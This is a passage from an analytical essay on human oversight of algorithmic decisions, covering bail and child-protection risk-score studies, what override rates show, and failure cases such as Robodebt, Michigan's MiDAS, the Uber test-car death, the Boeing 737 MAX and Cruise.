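In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around part of the problem by studying New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour is on record, and have a program jail the 10 it rates riskiest. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom strict judges released, without guessing how anyone would have behaved.

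In a simulation of a full policy, the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. This simulation relied on assumptions about people the judges had jailed. No judge saw the program's predictions, so the results can't show what happens when judges receive advice and may ignore it.

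### How good judges' overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who received recommendations from an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first US cities to use risk scores for bail. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the program's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

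A judge might override the program because she is stricter than its designers, even if she and the program rate the same defendants as risky. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores instead.

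She will have jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose that, in one group of low-scoring defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everybody would see it from 14%. Cases go to judges more or less at random, so 14% is a reasonable estimate for the whole group. Many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers don't have to extend the trend far.

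Without using the random assignment of judges, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

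These results don't give separate values for *c* and *w* in the oversight formula, because even a sensible release can turn out badly. But they suggest that, for most of these judges, overrides add more errors than they remove.

The good judges have similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the others, but are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, becoming much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

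A court can't simply let only the best tenth of its judges override the algorithm, though. Angelova and colleagues found that, even with thousands of cases, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably which ones override well. A benefits office with twenty officers would have even more trouble.

Judges may care about something other than misconduct, though the law in this city allows them to consider only that, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. A more serious problem is that arrests depend on police as well as defendants. If officers patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents will have more past arrests, which raise their scores, and more chances of a new arrest. The program will then look accurate partly because it predicts policing.

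### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a team led by Kosuke Imai and Jim Greiner tested algorithmic advice in hearings before a single judge from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 (Harvard University, 2024). In a random half of cases, the judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return to court.

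In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. They could work out the algorithm's recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it.

| Decision | Judge didn't see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose release, algorithm cash bail | 195 | 162 |
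| Judge chose cash bail, algorithm release | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cases with disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge overrode the AI's recommendations about 24% of the time. Harvard University reports 30%, but that figure matches the share of cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation and so couldn't reject it. The advice changed the outcome in a net 5.6% of cases, and most of the remaining agreement between the judge and the AI would have occurred without it.

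Randomisation also deals with part of the missing-outcome problem. The two groups of defendants should be alike, so the share who would have stayed out of trouble if released, *g*, is about the same in both. Each of these people is either correctly released or given unnecessary bail. Suppose, using invented figures, that the judge correctly releases 55% of all defendants without the advice and 57% with it. Unnecessary bail then falls from *g* − 55% to *g* − 57%, so we know the improvement is two percentage points even though we don't know *g*. In the actual study, the advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's accuracy.

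Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case by itself in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results it could have had. The first column of the table shows how. In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have required bail, so what that person did next is on record. Suppose a third of them, 65 people, were arrested again. The algorithm would then have required bail unnecessarily for the other 130. In another 89 cases the judge required bail and the algorithm would not have. We don't know what those defendants would have done if released, but even if bail was unnecessary in all 89 cases, the algorithm would have required unnecessary bail in 41 more cases than the judge did.

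The missing cases matter more for total errors. The algorithm could have made anywhere from 24 fewer errors than the judge (65 + 89 − 130) to 154 more. The published results have the same pattern. The algorithm clearly required unnecessary bail more often than the judge, particularly for non-white defendants, but there was generally no significant difference in how often the two released people who were later arrested.

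This result does not necessarily contradict the studies in which programs beat judges. Kleinberg's and Angelova's teams compared judges and programs at equal release rates, whereas the Dane County algorithm recommended bail in 36% of the cases in the first column and the judge required it in 25%. People chose the algorithm's cutoff for recommending bail, and a cautious cutoff can make the recommendations too harsh even when the score ranks defendants better than most judges do. Some of the algorithm's extra unnecessary bail recommendations may therefore come from the cutoff rather than from poor predictions.

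Deciding how harsh to be is part of governing. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge was preferable if imposing bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive about which was better.

The team also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the real judge and required more unnecessary bail. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it had to decide for itself when a risk was "too high", so this is weak evidence about what a good model could do with a carefully chosen policy.

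The trial's biggest limitation is that it had only one judge. If one judge in ten can beat a program, this judge may have been one of them. The results are also interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

### When an override isn't a mistake

It is harder to call an override an error in sentencing, because judges may legitimately consider more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. They looked at whether adopting the scores changed reoffending and imprisonment overall, so they did not have to estimate what each prisoner would have done if free.

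In an earlier version of the research, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants. Young people have high risk scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. A judge who ignores the score for this reason may be predicting reoffending perfectly well, but she is deciding how much punishment someone deserves. A program that predicts reoffending doesn't measure that, however accurate it is, so automating sentencing would change the aim of the law without a vote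 by any legislature.

Judges' own interests also affect how they use advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this is partly because the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release.

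Pressure from voters can have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, which suggests that accountability alone may not produce careful oversight, since greater scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

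Both findings suggest that officials treat a recommendation as more than information. A recommendation also changes whom people will blame, so an agency that adds one to a score changes its officials' incentives, perhaps without meaning to.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is evidence against both the hope that algorithms would greatly reduce jail populations and the fear that judges would follow them blindly.

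### Child protection

The most encouraging results come from child protection. US agencies receive roughly four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, and staff have to decide within minutes which families to visit. A child may die if they dismiss a call about real danger, but needless investigations frighten innocent parents and leave less time for children at risk.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in a Colorado county. Teams of about six workers discussed the reports every weekday morning. For randomly chosen families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Workers did not have to look at the score or follow it.

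Access to the score cut hospital admissions for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%, which implies a fall from about 21% to 15%. The workers didn't investigate more families overall. Gaps in harm between racial groups and between richer and poorer children roughly halved, and workers no longer investigated low-risk Black children at disproportionate rates.

Hospital records largely solve the missing-outcome problem here, because a hospital treats a child's broken arm whether or not a social worker has visited. The researchers could therefore follow families in both groups. They didn't need to observe what would have happened to a particular child under the other decision, which is impossible, because randomisation made the groups comparable.

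Having the algorithm's score didn't lead the workers to investigate more of the children it rated as high risk, so they didn't improve by obeying it. Their meeting notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to what the caller had just reported and to which adult had custody. The algorithm worked from past records and could not use the new allegation. The workers and the algorithm therefore had different information, which gave them an advantage over two people reading the same file.

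It is less clear whether the workers did better than the algorithm would have alone. No group of families had the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it could have done at best. Workers who saw the score did at least as well on harm and better on fairness, but the estimate for harm was imprecise. A 29% fall is also a surprisingly large effect from showing people one number, so it would be good for other counties to repeat the trial.

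In a partial repeat of the Colorado study, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened. This supports the Colorado result, although fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because a child who moves to a foster home also leaves behind neighbours and teachers who might have reported maltreatment. Foster care can also harm children, so placing more of them in it isn't necessarily a success.

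#### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether workers notice a machine's mistakes. The county's hotline staff had been using a risk score since August 2016. The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for certain facts about a family, which made some of the scores shown to staff too high or too low. Because the county was open about the fault, researchers were able to study what staff had done.

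De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even in cases the program had labelled mandatory investigations, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to disagree.

The researchers defined a mistake as a difference between the score on the screen and the score the program should have produced, which avoided the missing-outcome problem. This definition is sensible for studying a software fault, but it can't show whether workers notice when a correctly calculated score is a bad guide to a child's danger. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the right ones.

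These workers did better than the students in the automation bias experiments, who missed events that a flight computer failed to announce. This was probably because the workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves. If they had read only a summary written by the program, they would not have known about a conviction that the program left out.

People may also lose useful knowledge when software takes over a task entirely. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where chance determined whether analysts received their caseloads from a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the manager with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, probably because managers know which analyst suits which case. The experiment also found that suggesting a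 completion date for a case raised that share by about 4 points. Managers did better than the algorithm even though assigning cases within an office is an operating task with a measurable aim, which seems ideal for a machine.

### What an override rate means

Most agencies will never run a randomised trial. They are more likely to count how often staff override the program and present that figure as proof that people are in control.

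Officials in some services rarely change the program's result. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019), they did so in only 0.58% of cases. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers, who could raise the program's rating but not lower it, kept it in about 95% of cases.

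| Service | Share of cases in which officials departed from the program |
|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County | 24.5% |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | 18% |
| Domestic violence ratings in Spain | about 5% |
| Profiles of unemployed people in Poland | 0.58% |

A low override rate could mean that the program is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. For example, two benefits offices could each override 50 of the program's rulings in 10,000 claims, but have that same low rate for different reasons.

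| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors that officers correct | 40 | 50 |
| Correct rulings that officers spoil | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong rulings that remain | 20 | 950 |

Suppose two offices both have an override rate of 0.5%. Office A has a good program and alert staff, while Office B has a terrible program and staff who approve almost all of its output. Every one of Office B's overrides could still be correct.

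In Poland, the low rate looks more like a sign that clerks weren't checking. AlgorithmWatch attributed it to their lack of time, their fear of repercussions from supervisors and their belief that the process was objective, none of which depends on whether the profile was right. The Spanish figure is harder to interpret. Officers can raise a rating but not lower it, so the rate would be fairly low even if they checked every case carefully. They also fill in the questionnaire that produces the rating, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger could answer a borderline question differently and get a higher rating without an override being recorded.

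A high override rate isn't reassuring either. In the mid-Atlantic city, the good and bad judges overrode the program about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but their results differed.

The Dane County trial suggests a better measure. An agency can hide the program's answer in a random sample of cases and compare how often officers agree with it when they can and can't see it. The Dane County judge agreed with the algorithm 70% of the time without seeing its advice and 75% of the time after seeing it, so the judge was still deciding independently. If seeing the advice raised agreement from 70% to 99%, the agency would know that its officers had largely stopped deciding for themselves. That might be good if the program were much more accurate than the officers, but the agency could no longer claim that they were checking it.

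An agency can also check whether workers override the algorithm more often when it is wrong. Workers in Allegheny County did so when a software fault produced incorrect scores. Effective human review should show this pattern, whatever the overall override rate. Most offices have no such fault to learn from, but they could get the same information by planting errors or having specialists review a random sample of files.

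In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that most research gives little reason to believe people can do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a bad program by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, then blame that person when something goes wrong. A Polish clerk who has a few minutes per client and only nominal power to object is a good example of such a person.

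Green's remedy is institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed human check works, and win public approval before starting. The child-protection trials, most of which came later, partly counter his pessimism by showing that skilled people can use a score well when they have time to talk and information of their own. But the trials also support his proposal. The Colorado county had evidence that its arrangement worked because somebody tested it, and very few agencies test their own arrangements.

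### Language models in public offices

The programs in these studies produce a score or a category, which makes disagreement easy to count. A language model may instead summarise a file or draft a letter or ruling. An officer who deletes one sentence from a draft ruling may have corrected a serious error or just disliked the style, so an override rate would be even less informative than it is for scores.

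Early trials of language models in government have mostly measured time saved. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade (2025) found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Officers can also save time by not reading a file, and neither result shows how many mistakes the assistant made or how many of those mistakes staff caught.

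A benefits agency could find out with a version of the Dane County design. It would give officers an AI draft for a random half of claims and have them write the other half from scratch. Specialists who didn't know which rulings had started as AI drafts would review a sample, including rulings that nobody had appealed. They could count the wrong refusals in each half and check whether officers using drafts had missed facts that were in the original records but not in the model's summary.

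## Case histories of failure with and without human control

Field trials and road records average over thousands of decisions, so they rarely show how a particular decision went wrong. Official inquiries often can, because investigators get emails, videos and flight recorders and can ask witnesses what they knew and why they did or didn't act.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The scheme was supposed to recover benefits that people had received in error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that it relied heavily on "income averaging", which was neither accurate nor lawful as the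 government used it.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for the whole year. Without more detailed records, the program used the person's average fortnightly earnings for that year as their actual earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose an unemployed person gets A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. (These rules are simpler than the real ones.) A woman works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives the full benefit. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

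| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The program would bill a woman who owes nothing for 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. Averaging is safe only for people whose pay hardly varies, and many of them earn too much to claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

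Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated scheme started as many as 20,000 investigations a week. It told people to confirm or correct their income figures online, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, and averaged the income of those who didn't respond.

The false debts came from a governing decision, made by people, that a guess about somebody's income could count as proof of a debt. The program's arithmetic was right, and staff who applied averaging by hand in the scheme's early phase produced the same false debts. An officer checking each debt could have helped only if she had been free to reject the method and telephone the employer.

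Many people had a chance to reverse that decision. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet a few months later said no legislation was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

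APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it ran for three more years. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, although he told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought, "they can't possibly have done that". That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions, but the government didn't appeal. Instead, it cancelled or recalculated the debts of people who won and kept sending the same letters to everyone else.

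Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions of this kind and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which ended the scheme. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Holmes also criticised the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, whose offices could have intervened. In 2018 a law firm sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarked on how little interest officials had shown.

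Officials had reasons not to check whether the scheme was lawful. The budget already included the savings, and anyone who established that the scheme was unlawful would have had to tell a minister that the money wasn't coming. This problem is harder to fix than reviewer fatigue, because the people who could withdraw the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere.

The scheme ended only when a claimant, Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019. The government then refunded or cancelled the debts. It agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. Some people had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and their mothers gave evidence to the Commission.

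### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS program accused 49,910 people of fraud in 62,784 cases. The agency later reviewed the cases and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

The agency was under pressure to find money. According to STPP (2024), a University of Michigan policy group, unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% in the recession, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors had also told the agency that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

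MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. Many employers reported pay by the quarter, and the program could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, so someone who lost a job in February seemed to be working in March while claiming benefits. The program then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that claimants had stopped using once their benefits ended, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. It also searched six years back, so some of the accused hadn't thought about their claim since 2007. It automatically imposed fines of up to four times the money at issue.

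Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the program's conclusions. Unlike in Australia, a human check would probably have caught many errors here, because the legal question was whether the claimant had lied on purpose. An officer who saw an unanswered message in an abandoned account would have had no evidence of a deliberate lie.

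Published error rates for MiDAS measure different things. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But people who appeal are more likely than other accused people to be innocent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives 93% for fraud findings that no human had reviewed. Both figures are shares of fraud accusations, not of all unemployment claims. Some people whose fraud findings the agency reversed may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

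The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which kept many from appealing in time. The agency should have learned of the problem early from appeals, but the fault that produced the false accusations also suppressed complaints about them. A manager who saw how few people appealed could have concluded that the program was working well.

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide cases alone a few months after claimants sued in federal court. It refunded $20.8 million, and in October 2022 the State of Michigan announced a further $20 million settlement of a class action over property it had seized without due process. Four claimants who sued the contractors behind the program settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The court gave final approval to the class action settlement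 in January 2024, more than eight years after the accusations stopped and long after the state had taken many people's tax refunds or wages.

### The Uber test car

Nobody was supervising the systems in the benefits cases, but Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to be supervising an Uber test car as it drove itself through Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published its report in 2019.

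| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system changes its classification repeatedly, between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system identifies a collision risk and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

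The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It had detected her when she was about 110 metres away, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised many false alarms, and braking hard without need is dangerous. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second. It had also programmed the car to brake hard only if this would avoid a collision altogether. Otherwise the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually. By simple arithmetic, hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to about 15 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg, and she would have had a good chance of surviving.

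The Volvo that Uber converted had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while the test system was driving so that the two would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with slight variations, and its braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of the simulations.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. A talent show was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators.

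At least three parties could have prevented the death, and they knew different things. Vasquez knew where she was looking but, as far as the investigators established, knew little about how the system would fail. Engineers knew about the delay. Managers knew whether operators were paying attention, or could have found out by watching a few hours of video. Each party's design or behaviour was safe only if someone else did their job.

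In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this outcome a "moral crumple zone." In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That person may "[bear] the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the person's expense.

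The idea is easy to take too far. Uber's carelessness didn't make Vasquez innocent, and a company can't run safety tests if its operators are free to ignore the road. Elish's point is about how much blame a person bears compared with how much control she had. Vasquez could have watched the road, but she couldn't have put a second operator in the car or switched the Volvo's automatic braking back on.

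A crumple zone also does harm after the trial. If a company can settle the matter by dismissing one operator, the next operator gets the same dull job, delay and alarm. If an office disciplines a benefits officer for a bad refusal without asking how many files she had that day, her replacement is likely to make another.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed were paying attention and tried to save their aircraft until the end. The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 157.

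Boeing had given the aircraft new engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could raise it with a switch, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after they released the switch.

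Pilots didn't know about MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing reasoned that a false activation would look like a familiar fault, for which pilots already had a drill, and assumed they would react within about four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

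Three crews faced the fault on airline flights. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the evening before it crashed. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew worked out that they should cut power to the motor moving the tail. They landed safely. But the captain's note for the engineers mentioned only some of the warnings and left out what he had done to keep control, so the next morning's crew lacked information that could have saved them. Their captain corrected the nose more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who made weaker corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

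After that crash the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots about the procedure. The Ethiopian crew knew about it and cut power to the motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, apparently to get its help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials expected the drill to be good enough until then, so they too were relying on pilots to make up for a known fault. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

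In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures. That was true, and it is a good example of Elish's crumple zone. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the crew's actions, poor maintenance, and the design and approval of MCAS. US investigators also thought the Ethiopian inquiry had said too little about the crew. Better pilots might have saved both aircraft, as the first crew did. But an aircraft isn't safe enough to sell if it needs an unusually good crew, or a spare pilot, to survive the failure of one sensor.

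This case complicates the usual remedy of giving people the final say. The pilots had an off switch and strong reason to use it, but they lacked an accurate account of what the machine was doing and then ran out of time. Loss of manual flying skill, of the kind Bainbridge described, may have made matters worse, though pilots could not have learned that MCAS existed from flying skill alone.

### When the person at the controls makes it worse

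Human operators sometimes take over a vehicle that has stopped safely and drive it into a fence. Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis, whereas other companies' remote staff usually just advise the software while it drives. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, at least two of Tesla's crashes in Austin happened while a remote operator was driving.

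In July 2025 the safety monitor in one car asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the car's speed and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers.

The crash reports are too brief to explain why the operators made these mistakes. A remote driver sees the road through cameras, can't feel the car move, and has to wait for pictures to arrive and commands to reach the car. At 9 miles per hour a car covers about two metres in half a second, so even a short delay could matter beside a kerb. Carelessness would explain the crashes equally well. Each car had software, a monitor on board and a remote operator, yet still hit a stationary object. The monitor may have assumed that the operator could see the fence.

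These crashes were small, and two crashes are little evidence of how often remote driving fails. They do show that adding a person changes the system, and a company needs to test that change like any other. They also suggest that a person who takes over should begin with something hard to get wrong, such as keeping the car still.

#### What Cruise left out

No person controlled the Cruise robotaxi that injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in another car hit her first and fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi was designed to pull over after a minor collision, so it tried to do so and dragged her about 20 feet with part of its weight on her. She survived with severe injuries.

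Pulling over is a sensible rule for most crashes, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and engineers at Exponent, whom the company hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. A driver could have got out and looked under the car. An average crash rate hides rare cases like this one, in which the software lacked knowledge that almost any person would have had.

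The second failure was entirely human. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's staff met regulators that day and tried to show them the full video, but a poor internet connection may have hidden the end of it. The staff had decided to rely on the video, and none of them mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also gave journalists an account that ended before the car moved off again.

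Quinn Emanuel blamed this on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise had paid for the investigation, so the conclusion about intent may deserve some caution. In 2024 the company admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. Officials had the power to do so on the first day, but they didn't have the relevant fact. Institutional oversight depends on honest information, and in this case the company being overseen controlled most of it. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Cruise could probably have fixed the software's mistake, but regaining the trust of the officials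 it had misled proved much harder.

### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous example used to argue for keeping a person in the loop is a decision by a Soviet officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

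No public inquiry has examined that night, and much of the story comes from Petrov himself. By his account, he thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar operators, who could have confirmed a launch a little later, saw nothing. Soviet investigators eventually traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov later said he had never been sure and put the odds at about 50-50.

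His reasoning was better than that suggests. Suppose a new warning system raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1%. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even if the system never misses an attack. An alarm that shows five missiles is even less credible. Petrov had reason to doubt the alarm because he had information about how a nuclear war would probably start, which the software didn't use. The child-protection workers in Colorado also had information that their algorithm didn't use.

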